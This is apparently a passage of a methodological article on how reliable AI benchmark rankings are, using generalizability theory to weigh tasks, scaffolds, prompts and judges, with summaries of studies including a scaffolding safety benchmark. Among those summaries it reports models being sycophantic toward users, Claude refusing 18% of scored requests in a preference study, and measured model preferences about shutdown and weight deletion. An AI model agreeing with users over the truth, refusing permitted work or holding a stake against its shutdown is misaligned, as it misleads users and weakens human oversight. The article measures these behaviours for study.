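For a worked example, let the model component be 1, the model-by-task component 1, the model-by-scaffold component 0.5 and the residual 3.29, all on the log-odds scale. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the error is 1/50 + 0.5/2 + 3.29/100, or about 0.30, and the coefficient is 1/1.30, or 0.77. Most of the error, 0.25, comes from the scaffolds. Here are other ways to spend the same 100 runs per model:

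| Tasks | Scaffolds | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.79 |

For a fixed number of runs, the best ratio of tasks to scaffolds equals the ratio of their interaction components. Here that ratio is two to one, which gives about 14 tasks and 7 scaffolds. This is barely better than 20 tasks and 5 scaffolds, and an evaluator who has to install and debug each scaffold would probably prefer to use 5.

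An evaluator can improve reliability without any extra runs. Suppose the evaluator has ten scaffolds and runs each of the 50 tasks with only two of them, using every scaffold equally often and the same pairings of tasks and scaffolds for every model. Each model's average now covers 50 tasks and ten scaffolds, and the coefficient rises to 0.91. Brennan's 1992 teaching module, *Generalizability Theory*, has a small example of the same effect. The coefficient is 0.74 when the same two people mark all three essays, and 0.76 when each essay has a different pair of markers.

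### The ceiling on extra tasks

If the evaluator keeps two scaffolds and adds tasks without limit, the model-by-task term and the residual shrink to zero, but the scaffold term stays at 0.25. The coefficient approaches 1/1.25, or 0.80, and can't go higher. In general the ceiling is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model×scaffold}}/k}$$

In this example, the ceiling would be 0.67 with one scaffold and 0.86 with three. Using 20 tasks with five scaffolds would give a better ranking than using a million tasks with two. Hardy and colleagues find that on the real leaderboards they studied, unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most about 0.1.

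The same limit applies to judges and to anything else an evaluation uses only a few of. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the emojis that language models had chosen for 290 sentences. With three annotators, no number of sentences would bring the coefficient to 0.8, but 27 annotators rating the same 290 sentences would. The ranking also depended on individual annotators. Claude 3 Haiku was third overall, but first when one annotator's ratings were left out and last when another's were.

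*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this ceiling for benchmarks on which language models act as judges. Nine judges scored answers from 42 combinations of model and prompt on a scale from 0 to 5. On questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the ceiling with one judge was 0.60, and reaching 0.8 with 30 questions would require 25 judges. But the nine included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to just under 0.80 and five judges were enough.

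The method of judging mattered even more. When judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the ceiling with a single judge was about 0.99. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A high coefficient doesn't rule out such a bias, because it measures only how consistently the evaluation ranks the systems.

### When the same variance becomes signal

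The formula for models treats a good fit between a model and its scaffold as error, but if the object of measurement is the system, the fit is signal. The variance of true averages then includes the scaffold's main effect and the interaction between model and scaffold. Every interaction with tasks still counts as error:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{scaffold}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model×scaffold}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{scaffold}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model×scaffold}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model×task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{scaffold×task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{n}}$$

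This calculation needs two more components. Suppose the scaffold component is 0.5 and the scaffold-by-task component is 1. With 50 tasks, the signal is 2 and the error is 5.29/50, so the coefficient for systems is 0.95, compared with 0.77 for models on the same tasks and runs. It is higher because the model-by-scaffold component of 0.5 now counts as signal instead of error, and because the scaffold's main effect, which canceled out when comparing models, now helps separate the systems. The coefficient can also approach 1 as the number of tasks grows, because every error term shrinks.

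A researcher can also keep the model as the object but restrict the claim to the two scaffolds in the evaluation. The scaffolds are then fixed, as defined in the previous section, so the model-by-scaffold term of 0.25 again counts as signal and the coefficient is 0.96. But Brennan warns that such a conclusion can't be extended to conditions outside the restricted set. The models could rank differently with a third scaffold, even though the coefficient for these two is 0.96.

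The object doesn't have to be an AI model or system. *Knowledge without Wisdom* looks for errors that language models share when they rate school lessons. A quirk of a single model is noise for that purpose, and the paper calculates how many models and prompts are needed to average such quirks out.

### Absolute scores

For a claim about the level a model reaches, the main effects of task and scaffold and the interaction between them also count as error. The absolute coefficient, or index of dependability, therefore adds three terms to the error: the task component divided by $n$, the scaffold component divided by $k$, and the task-scaffold interaction component divided by $nk$. The absolute coefficient can never be higher than the coefficient for rankings. In Brennan's essay example, the absolute coefficient is 0.68 and the coefficient for rankings is 0.74.

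Doctors need an absolute measurement when they check whether a patient's blood pressure is above 120. Brennan reports a 1988 study by Llabre and colleagues in which 40 people had their blood pressure taken three times in each of three places. In the laboratory, a single systolic reading (the higher of the two figures) had an absolute coefficient of 0.84. At home it was 0.38, and it took six readings to reach 0.79. Each person's own readings varied far more at home than in the laboratory, while the differences between people were about the same in both places.

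### Ranking methods

Now suppose an evaluator wants to rank several prompts or reasoning strategies with one model, so the object is the method. The scores are pass rates in percentage points, and the variance components are 4 for method, 36 for method-by-task, 400 for task and 100 for the residual. Methods then typically differ from the average method by about 2 points overall, but a method's advantage on a single task typically differs from its overall advantage by 6 points in either direction. A residual of 100 is about what chance produces when each pass rate comes from 25 runs and the model passes half of them.

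With $n$ tasks, the coefficient is

$$\frac{4}{4 + 36/n + 100/n}$$

Five tasks give a reliability of 0.13, and a hundred give 0.75. Reaching 0.8 takes 136 tasks. Under the same normality assumption as before, five tasks put about 62% of pairs of methods in the right order, compared with 83% for a hundred tasks.

The task component, 400, is by far the largest, but it is not part of this calculation. It matters for an absolute claim, such as "this method passes 60% of tasks like these", so the absolute coefficient is only 0.04 with five tasks and 0.43 with a hundred.

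Adding runs helps much less here than adding tasks. If the five tasks are repeated until they have as many total runs as the hundred-task design, the coefficient is 0.33. Unlimited runs would raise it only to 0.36, because the methods' particular strengths and weaknesses on those five tasks would remain.

The number of tasks needed also depends heavily on how much the methods differ. If they typically differed by 4 points instead of 2, the method component would be 16 and 34 tasks would be enough for a coefficient of 0.8. The coefficient describes the ranking of the whole group, so the standard error of the difference is more useful for comparing two particular methods.

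The analysis so far applies only to the one model evaluated. To claim that a method is better for models in general, the evaluator would also have to treat models as a source of error. The total error would then include the method-by-model variance component divided by the number of models. With only one model, this term would put another limit on the ranking's reliability, however many tasks the evaluation included.

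### What can make the projection wrong

A design study assumes that the tasks and methods are random samples from the population that the claim covers. Brennan concedes that this assumption is "seldom if ever literally true" but considers it a useful idealisation. The tasks and methods must also be exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance sets one apart from another in a way that matters for the result. The effects in the equation must be uncorrelated but need not be normally distributed. The projection holds only for new designs that draw on the same kinds of tasks, methods and models as the first study.

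The most common practical problem is that the first study includes too few levels of some source. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzes five models, each tested on four benchmarks with four scaffolds. The coefficient for models was 0.25, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be almost worthless or very good. The paper also projects a coefficient of 0.51 for eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, but this figure is a weak basis for planning because it comes from the same uncertain components. Brennan recommends that the first study include many levels of every source and be fully crossed, because a crossed design lets the evaluator estimate the reliability of the largest number of other designs.

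The variance between the objects being ranked is often the hardest component to estimate. Anand had 350,000 judgments but only 42 objects, and the uncertainty about the variance between them was larger than the estimate itself. But the smallest difference the benchmark could detect was known to within about 7%, because it depends only on the error components, which can be estimated well from that many judgments. Anand therefore prefers this smallest detectable difference to the coefficient as the main result.

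Scaffolds are rarely close to a random sample. In the data that Hardy and colleagues analysed, each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, typically a general-purpose one and one that the benchmark's developers had built for it. The estimated interaction therefore partly reflects the difference between general and specialised scaffolds. The interaction may be larger or smaller for an evaluator choosing among several general-purpose scaffolds, and adding tasks or models to the data would not show which.

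Saturated tasks also provide little information for ranking models. Stanford AIMS Lab measures the information a task provides about a model's ability by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of passing. A task that a model passes 98% of the time provides only about 8% as much information as one it passes half the time. A benchmark can therefore have a high overall coefficient because it separates weak models from strong ones, yet be nearly useless for ranking the strongest.

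Even without saturation, reliability falls when the models perform similarly. If the model component in the first example were 0.25 instead of 1, the coefficient for 50 tasks and two scaffolds would drop from 0.77 to 0.45, with no change to the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to re-estimate reliability as the group of competing models changes.

Finally, each repeated run has to generate a new response. When Anand first sent the judges the same answers again, the software that passed on the requests returned a stored copy of the earlier reply in 99.8% of cases. The variance due to chance therefore appeared to be zero, and only the identification numbers on the replies revealed the mistake.

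## Experiments that vary the prompt or the reasoning strategy

An evaluator needs variance components estimated from data to use the formulas for planning an evaluation. Several research groups have estimated them by running many prompts or reasoning strategies on the same tasks. Their estimates of the share of variance due to the prompt range from about 2% to about 74%. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how varied the prompts were, what the researchers scored and whether they counted the prompt's interactions with other factors.

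### Early findings on wording and format

Researchers first described prompt sensitivity as the gap between the best and the worst prompt. According to Messing, a 2024 paper by Sclar and colleagues on "spurious features in prompt design" found that changing only the formatting could make the same model's accuracy vary by up to 76 percentage points. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) credits another early paper, by Mizrahi and colleagues, with showing that averaging over many prompts can reverse an evaluation's conclusions.

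The gap between the best and worst prompts grows with the number of prompts tested, and it is not a share of variance. If the average scores of prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five points, four prompts will typically span about 10 points and a hundred prompts about 25. The 76-point gap shows that a bad format can drastically lower a score, but it is a poor estimate of how much two ordinary prompts will differ.

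Ball and colleagues' mango-counting test showed that rewording a question can change a score by far more than sampling error. They also studied other calculations with a single correct answer, such as multiplying two numbers, and concluded that intuitions formed by dealing with people are very unreliable for predicting which changes won't affect a model.

### When the scoring creates the effect

Part of this sensitivity may come from the software that grades the answers. If one prompt leads a model to reply "B" and another leads it to reply "the second option is correct", a program that accepts only a single letter will reject the second reply, even though the model chose the same option both times.

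Messing wrote five prompts for the MMLU experiment but analyzed only four. The fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies to it were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Excluding the fifth prompt makes sense for a claim about what the models know, but for a company whose software uses that prompt, the cut-off replies would be real failures.

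Comparisons of reasoning strategies have the same problem. Potatmitis and colleagues tested ten strategies on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and then tested them again after clarifying the prompts and improving the program that reads the answers. All ten average scores rose, but by very different amounts. Here are five of them, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Strategy | Original set-up | Improved set-up |
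|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 10.6 | 31.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 27.6 | 39.8 |
| Vote among several chains of reasoning | 22.8 | 41.0 |
| Planning by simulating future steps | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Evolutionary search over partial solutions | 45.8 | 54.6 |

In the original set-up, step-by-step reasoning beat a direct answer by 17 points. After the researchers improved the prompts and the answer-reading program, that lead fell to 8.5 points. Voting scored nearly five points worse than a single chain of reasoning before the changes and about one point better afterwards, though the one-point difference is within the margin of error. Planning fell from third to sixth among the ten strategies. Because the researchers changed the prompts and the program together, the results don't show how much of the gain came from each.

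Better scoring doesn't remove all the sensitivity, though. In Ball and colleagues' counting test, accuracy also fell sharply when they changed only the words in the lists. The correct reply was still a number, so it's not obvious how the new words could have affected the grading.

An experiment in which models labelled tweets provides stronger evidence. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether each of 3,000 tweets contained offensive language or hate speech, and set up the task in 12 different ways. The share of tweets that a model labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the set-up. Unusable responses can't explain this range, because there was only one among the 756,000 collected.

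### Small edits and different strategies

Messing compared four MMLU prompts that, by design, kept the task, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring the same. The experiment used 200 questions, three models and three temperatures, with eight runs per combination. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts. Differences between questions, including those between subjects, accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average, and the interaction between questions and models accounted for another 10.5%.

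The 2.7% share for prompts depends on the number of prompts, because averaging over four of them divides every prompt term by four. With one prompt, the prompt terms would make up about 10% of the variance if the components stayed the same.

Varying the prompt can also be useful when it accounts for only a small share of the variation in results. An evaluator who has run every available question with one prompt can't reduce the error further by adding questions. In Messing's simulations, adding prompts at that point reduced the error to about half that of the single-prompt design.

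Prompts that ask for different approaches have much larger effects. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 responses for each combination of model and prompt. An automated system rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged these ratings within each response.

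One of the ten prompts was the standard instruction from a psychological test of creativity. Five others used deliberate strategies, such as giving an example, warning against generic ideas or telling the model to act as a highly creative person. The remaining four made minor changes, such as adding spelling mistakes or moving information around. The choice of prompt accounted for 36.4% of the variance in originality, almost as much as the choice of model (40.9%). The interaction between prompt and model accounted for 12.1%, and differences between repeated responses for 10.6%.

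The share for prompts would presumably have been smaller if the researchers had tested only the minor changes. It may also be specific to plastic bottles, the only object the prompts asked about. The experiment can't show whether a prompt produces original ideas in general or only for bottles. A version with fifty objects could estimate how much the effect of a prompt depends on the object, along with the effect of the object itself.

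*BrittleBench* (2026), which Messing cites, found that changes to the input that preserved its meaning explained nearly half of the variance in performance. Messing's own experiment found a smaller effect, perhaps partly because it kept the text of each question fixed and changed only the instructions around it.

### What the researchers scored

Haase and colleagues also analysed the same responses by counting the ideas instead of rating them. The prompt's share of the variance fell from 36.4% to 4.2%. Models accounted for 51.3%, repeated responses for 33.7%, and the interaction between prompt and model for 10.8%. They had expected the prompt to have a small effect because their prompts were meant to elicit better ideas and did not address how many to give. A prompt's share of the variance therefore depends partly on whether the prompts are meant to change what is being scored.

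The prompt's effect on results also depends on whether the score is based on a single answer or an average. Reiter and colleagues kept the wording of their definitions fixed and varied three features of the task. The models judged offensive language and hate speech either in separate requests or together, in one of two orders. They received tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and were or were not asked for a confidence score. Each of the seven models completed all 12 combinations three times.

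On individual labels, the average effects of these choices explained less than 1% of the variance. Most of it came from the tweets themselves, which accounted for 59% of the variance in offensive-language labels and 56% in hate-speech labels. But researchers often use such labels to estimate how common something is, and for that purpose they average over all the tweets. The standard deviations in that average, in percentage points, were:

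| Source | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Task design, including its interaction with models | 5.60 | 5.72 |
| Model | 3.25 | 6.93 |

When these figures are squared to give variances, task design accounts for about 74% of the total for offensive language and 40% for hate speech. The same 5.6-point shift would account for only about 2% of the variance of a single offensive-language label. Its share is larger in the average over 3,000 tweets because averaging removes most of the variation between tweets without reducing the effect of task design.

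Repeated runs would not have revealed the problem. Median agreement between the three runs with the same model and design was 0.91 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. Changing the design but not the model lowered it to 0.76.

People also change their labels when researchers change the task. Reiter and colleagues compared the models with human annotators who had labelled the same tweets using five versions of the instructions. For people, the standard deviation between versions was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. For the models, it was 4.6 and 5.1 points across the six designs that did not ask for confidence. The human and model versions differed, so the comparison is rough. Asking about both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points but raised it for the models by 2.7. This difference supports Ball and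 colleagues' warning about relying on human intuition.

### Effects that differ between models and tasks

A small average effect can hide large differences between models. In Reiter and colleagues' experiment, showing six tweets at once raised the average hate-speech rate by 1.8 points, but the rate rose for three models and fell for four.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* reports a similar pattern. Sixteen language models rated lesson transcripts on seven aspects of teaching, using several prompting techniques. The paper analyses the squared difference between each rating and the learning gains of the teacher's pupils. The prompt's average effect accounted for about 2% of the variance in this squared difference. Interactions involving the prompt accounted for about 22%, mostly because the effect of a prompt depended on the particular combination of model and lesson.

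The 95% interval for the 2% estimate runs from 0 to 58%, so the prompt could still have a large average effect. The estimate also describes how far ratings were from pupils' progress, and that progress depends on much besides teaching. Scoring the same ratings against expert judgments could give a different share.

The way researchers group the sources of variance can also change how important the prompt appears. Messing analysed a safety benchmark in which three language models judged 141 responses, using five versions of the judging prompt. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average. The interaction between prompt and judge accounted for 12.4%, which is included in the 73% that Messing attributed to judges. Someone studying the prompt could reasonably count the same 12.4% as an effect of the prompt.

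Interactions matter most when a researcher wants to know how models differ. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested this with questions about what models prefer, a subject of research on whether AI systems have welfare. The study presented eight models with 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations.

Hung used five question formats. In the first, the model chooses between two outcomes. In the second, it predicts which it would choose, and in the third, it gives an exchange rate between outcomes. In the last two, it collects points until the penalty attached to them becomes too high. One of these describes the penalty in numbers and the other in words. Each combination of model, format and outcome had five repeats. The variance analysis needed a complete table, so it covers only five of the models and excludes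 Claude, Llama and Hermes, which had too many missing scores.

The measurement target is a model's profile, meaning how it scores the 15 outcomes relative to each other. Differences between models' profiles that stayed the same across formats accounted for 2.7% of the variance in single scores, while differences that changed with the format accounted for 18.6%. So about 88% of the variance between models' profiles depended on the format. In 200 simulated data sets with no format effect, the same calculation never gave more than 44%.

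The interaction between format and outcome was even larger, at 29.7%, but it shifted all models' scores together, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

With five formats and five repeats, the generalizability coefficient for the profiles was 0.35. Hung calculates that reaching 0.8 would take about 38 formats, but this assumes the formats are independent samples, which they clearly are not. Choosing an outcome and predicting that choice gave almost identical profiles (correlation 0.99), while the choice format and the verbal cost format correlated at −0.29. Thirty-eight variations on the same few ideas would probably not be enough, and fewer formats that really differ might do better.

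Some preferences were much more stable than others. When Hung analysed each outcome separately, the coefficient for human oversight was 0.89. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the ability to leave a distressing conversation, the estimated difference between models across formats was zero. These estimates are uncertain because they come from only five models.

The table compares the shares of variance due to tasks and methods in these studies. Dashes mark effects that the researchers did not separate:

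| Study and score | Methods compared | Tasks | Method: average effect | Method: interactions | Method: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, average MMLU accuracy | 4 similar prompts | 80% | – | – | 2.7% |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 10 prompts | one task only | 36.4% | 12.1% | 48.5% |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | 10 prompts | one task only | 4.2% | 10.8% | 15.0% |
| *Knowledge without Wisdom*, squared error | several prompting techniques | 14% | 2% | 22% | 24% |
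| Hung, preference scores | 5 question formats | 18% | removed before the analysis | 48% | 48% |
| Reiter and colleagues, offensive-language rate | 12 task designs | 1% | – | – | 74% |
| Reiter and colleagues, hate-speech rate | 12 task designs | 1% | – | – | 40% |

The difference between the first row and the last two comes partly from how the studies were designed. Messing averaged over 200 questions and compared nearly identical prompts, while Reiter and colleagues averaged over 3,000 tweets and changed the structure of the task. The larger sample and the change in task structure both make the share for tasks smaller and the share for methods larger in Reiter and colleagues' study.

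### Which models took part

The prompt's share of the variance also depends on which models are compared. Haase and colleagues tested 12 models, from Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, to large commercial models such as Gemini 3 Pro. Someone who has already chosen a model can ignore the variance between models. The prompt and its interaction with the model account for about 82% of the remaining variance in originality and 31% of the remaining variance in the number of ideas.

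A single unusual model can also contribute a lot of the variation. In Reiter and colleagues' experiment, six of the seven models had an average agreement above 0.79 when they repeated the same task design. The seventh, the small Llama 3.1 8B, had agreement as low as 0.19 in some designs. Hung's analysis, however, leaves out the models that were hardest to test, such as Claude, which refused 18% of the scored requests and always answered exactly zero in the exchange-rate format. The measured effect of the format might be even larger if such a model could be included.

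Sclar and colleagues found a gap of up to 76 points between prompts, while Messing found one of 1.4, but Messing kept the answer format fixed and compared only four prompts. The two results measure different things, so they can't show whether models have become less sensitive to prompts. To find out, researchers would need to run the same set of prompts on old and new models and grade all the answers in the same way.

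### Reasoning strategies across tasks

Potatmitis and colleagues tested the widest range of strategies. Their ten strategies include the five in the table above, as well as alternating between reasoning and actions, learning from criticism of earlier attempts, and searching through a tree of partial solutions. They ran each strategy 30 times on six benchmarks, which cover arithmetic puzzles, programming, questions that require several documents, science problems, difficult exam questions and sonnet writing. In a separate experiment, they tested 12 models with a simple direct prompt.

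They split the variance of individual scores in a fixed order, first among benchmarks, strategies and their interaction, then the difficulty of each question and its interaction with the strategy, then repeated runs, and finally the number of tokens used. Together these sources explained 75.2% of the variance in the strategy experiment. The largest shares came from the interaction between benchmark and strategy, question difficulty, and the interaction between strategy and question. Repeated runs accounted for 1.2% of the variance in this experiment and 0.6% in the experiment with 12 models.

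Repeated runs can disagree more than these small figures suggest, because the repeat term measures only shifts in the average of a whole run. If one question flips from right to wrong and another flips from wrong to right, the average stays the same. With 50 to 109 questions in each benchmark, independent flips would put only about 1% or 2% of their variance into the repeat term. Most of the rest would end up in the unexplained part, which was 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models, so a large share of that part is probably chance. On the questions that require several documents, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs.

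Models that were better at programming also tended to be better at sonnets (a correlation of 0.55 across the 12 models), but strategies that helped with programming tended to do worse on sonnets (a correlation of −0.49 across the strategies). A benchmark that separates models well may also be of little use for comparing strategies. On the arithmetic puzzles, model scores ranged from 0 to 96%, but no strategy got GPT-4.1 Nano above about 21%. A stronger model might have left more room for the strategies to differ.

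Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about reasoning. On the questions that require several documents, the multi-step strategies could look up information, so part of their effect there may come from access to a tool. All ten strategies ran on the same model, so the researchers could not estimate how the effect of a strategy depends on the model. For example, a model that already reasons at length before answering may gain little from a prompt that tells it to think step by step.

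### Why the results may not carry over to long tasks

None of these experiments covers tasks that take a system hours of work with files and tools. Reiter and colleagues note that they did not test agents that work over many turns, and Hung used single questions. *ReasonBENCH* tested even its more elaborate strategies on short problems, with most individual responses limited to 200 or 300 tokens.

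A prompt could matter more in a long task than on a quiz, because an instruction to run the tests before changing any code, for example, might prevent an early mistake that would spoil all the later steps. But the effect of the wording could also fade, because a system that misunderstands an instruction may later see an error message and correct itself. The variance components from short tasks can't be used to predict which of these effects is larger.

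Repeating the same experiments with long tasks would also take far more running time. Messing's MMLU design requires 57,600 answers, and Haase and colleagues collected 12,000. If each answer took an hour, the smaller experiment would take 12,000 hours. Researchers would have to use far fewer tasks, prompts and repeats, which would make the interactions between them harder to estimate.

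## Experiments that vary the scaffold

A prompt changes what a model reads before it answers. A scaffold also determines how many times the model is called for each answer, what each call contains and which tools are available. This gives evaluators more ways to raise a score, but also to invalidate the evaluation without noticing. Several researchers have run the same models on the same tasks in different scaffolds. In most of these experiments the scaffold made little difference on average, but it changed some models' scores on some tasks by more than 25 percentage points.

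### Types of scaffold

In a ReAct scaffold, the model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it has an answer. A multi-agent scaffold assigns different roles to separate calls, often to the same model, so that one call drafts an answer and another criticises it. In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first writes a complete plan without using tools. A new conversation then starts from that plan and carries it out with tools. In a map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the task into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a last call combines the answers.

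Scaffolds of the same type can still differ a lot. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding scaffolds, identifies 12 dimensions on which they vary and cautions against judging any one dimension in isolation. An experiment with three scaffolds covers only a few of the possible combinations.

### Safety benchmarks in four configurations

The largest of the experiments is *Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras of Harvard University. Developers usually measure safety with a single direct call to the model, and Gringras tested whether such scores still hold inside a scaffold. The main hypotheses and the analysis plan were public before data collection began. Six models took part: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro. They answered questions from four benchmarks:

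- BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias. Many of its passages don't contain the answer, and the unbiased choice is then to say so.
- TruthfulQA (817 questions) tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 requests together) test whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that only sound dangerous.
- The sycophancy benchmark (500 questions) tests whether a model simply agrees with a user's stated opinion.

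Each model answered by direct call, in a ReAct scaffold, in a multi-agent scaffold with a critic, and in a map-reduce scaffold. Gringras scored every response as safe or unsafe and removed invalid records, including 2,000 sycophancy answers that had come from the wrong Gemini model. That left 60,112 responses:

| Configuration | Safe responses | Change from direct call, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | – |
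| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 |

The 95% interval for map-reduce runs from −8.1 to −6.4. Gringras had decided in advance that a difference of less than two points would be too small to affect a deployment decision, and the ReAct and multi-agent effects are within that margin.

The ReAct result is less informative than it looks because the only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt. The models used these tools in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. In the others, they answered in one call with some extra instructions. A ReAct scaffold with web search could have a very different effect.

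The multi-agent average hides changes in opposite directions on different benchmarks:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

The critic's instructions were to look for biased, unsafe and incorrect answers. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on those whose passage didn't. The critic apparently made the models more cautious, which helps only when the cautious answer is correct.

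Gringras compared chains of four model calls that differed only in their review instructions, using 300 questions each from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Neutral instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than four points for every model. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, while aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised all six TruthfulQA scores. Every chain had the same number of calls, so part of the scaffold's apparent effect comes from the prompts inside it.

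Models also reacted differently to the same scaffold. Map-reduce cost Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek about 15 points each over all the benchmarks, but slightly raised the scores of Llama 4 and Gemini. The contrast was greatest on the sycophancy benchmark, where these were the shares of answers that resisted the user's opinion:

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
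| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus led Llama by 38 points with a direct call and by just over two with map-reduce. Gringras found that Opus carried the user's political leaning, values or opinions into its sub-questions about half the time, and Llama about a quarter of the time, which may explain why the lead shrank. When Opus did this, it resisted the user's opinion in 18.7% of cases, compared with 46.0% otherwise. This analysis was exploratory and shows only an association. The range across the five models also shrank, from 38 points to 16, which could have happened if map-reduce simply made their answers more random.

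### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. When the map-reduce scaffold split up a question, the sub-questions almost never included the answer options. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of the original inputs contained recognisable options, but only eight of the 423 sub-questions did. The calls that answered the sub-questions were therefore mostly answering open-ended questions. The last call received the full question with its options, and had to match those options to answers written without them.

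To see how much this mattered, Gringras added the options to every sub-question, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. These are the numbers of safe answers out of 200:

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
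| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama, though the note may also have contributed to the recovery. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the loss. On a similar set of questions, the models' scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points when they reasoned step by step in a single call with the options in view.

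A small test of commercial software also suggests that splitting up a task need not lower scores this much. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, has its own map-reduce chain, in which each worker also receives the original question. On the same 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 4 points with LangChain's chain and 28 points with Gringras's version.

Some of the loss also came from replies that the scoring program couldn't read. For Opus, the share of such replies rose from 0.3% with a direct call to 5.7% with map-reduce, and excluding them reduces its loss on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 points. The 7.3-point drop is real for anyone who uses this map-reduce scaffold on these benchmarks, but as Gringras acknowledges, it doesn't straightforwardly show that the models' underlying safety got worse.

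### Multiple choice and open-ended questions

The missing options led Gringras to test the question format itself. Five models answered 220 questions with the options and again without them. They did so by direct call and in a scaffold that gave the full question to three workers and combined their answers. The table also includes two comparison sets, the general-knowledge test MMLU and a set of factual questions about AI:

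| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The scaffold made almost no difference here. On multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers were correct or safe with the scaffold, and the same number were without it. On open-ended questions, the counts were 837 with it and 843 without it. The question format did change which model came first on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% on multiple-choice questions, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% on open-ended ones.

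The formats also required different scoring. A program read the letters of the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could explain part of the gains. Leniency can't easily explain the drop on MMLU, unless the judge was lenient on some benchmarks and strict on others. A few MMLU questions made little sense without their options, and removing three of these reduced the MMLU gap for direct calls from 8.8 to 6.0 points. The near-zero result for facts about AI is based on only ten questions, and its 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points.

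A small scoring error can produce a larger gap than most scaffolds do. Gringras tested commercial scaffolds and found a 48-point difference between two of them, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, on factual questions about AI. The scoring program looked for a single capital letter, so it mistook the "I" in replies that began "I can determine that" for an answer. Fixing this error reduced the gap to 15 points.

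### Testing the 33-to-1 ratio

An appendix to *Safety Under Scaffolding* splits the variance of the 60,112 responses, with the direct call counted as one of four scaffolds:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
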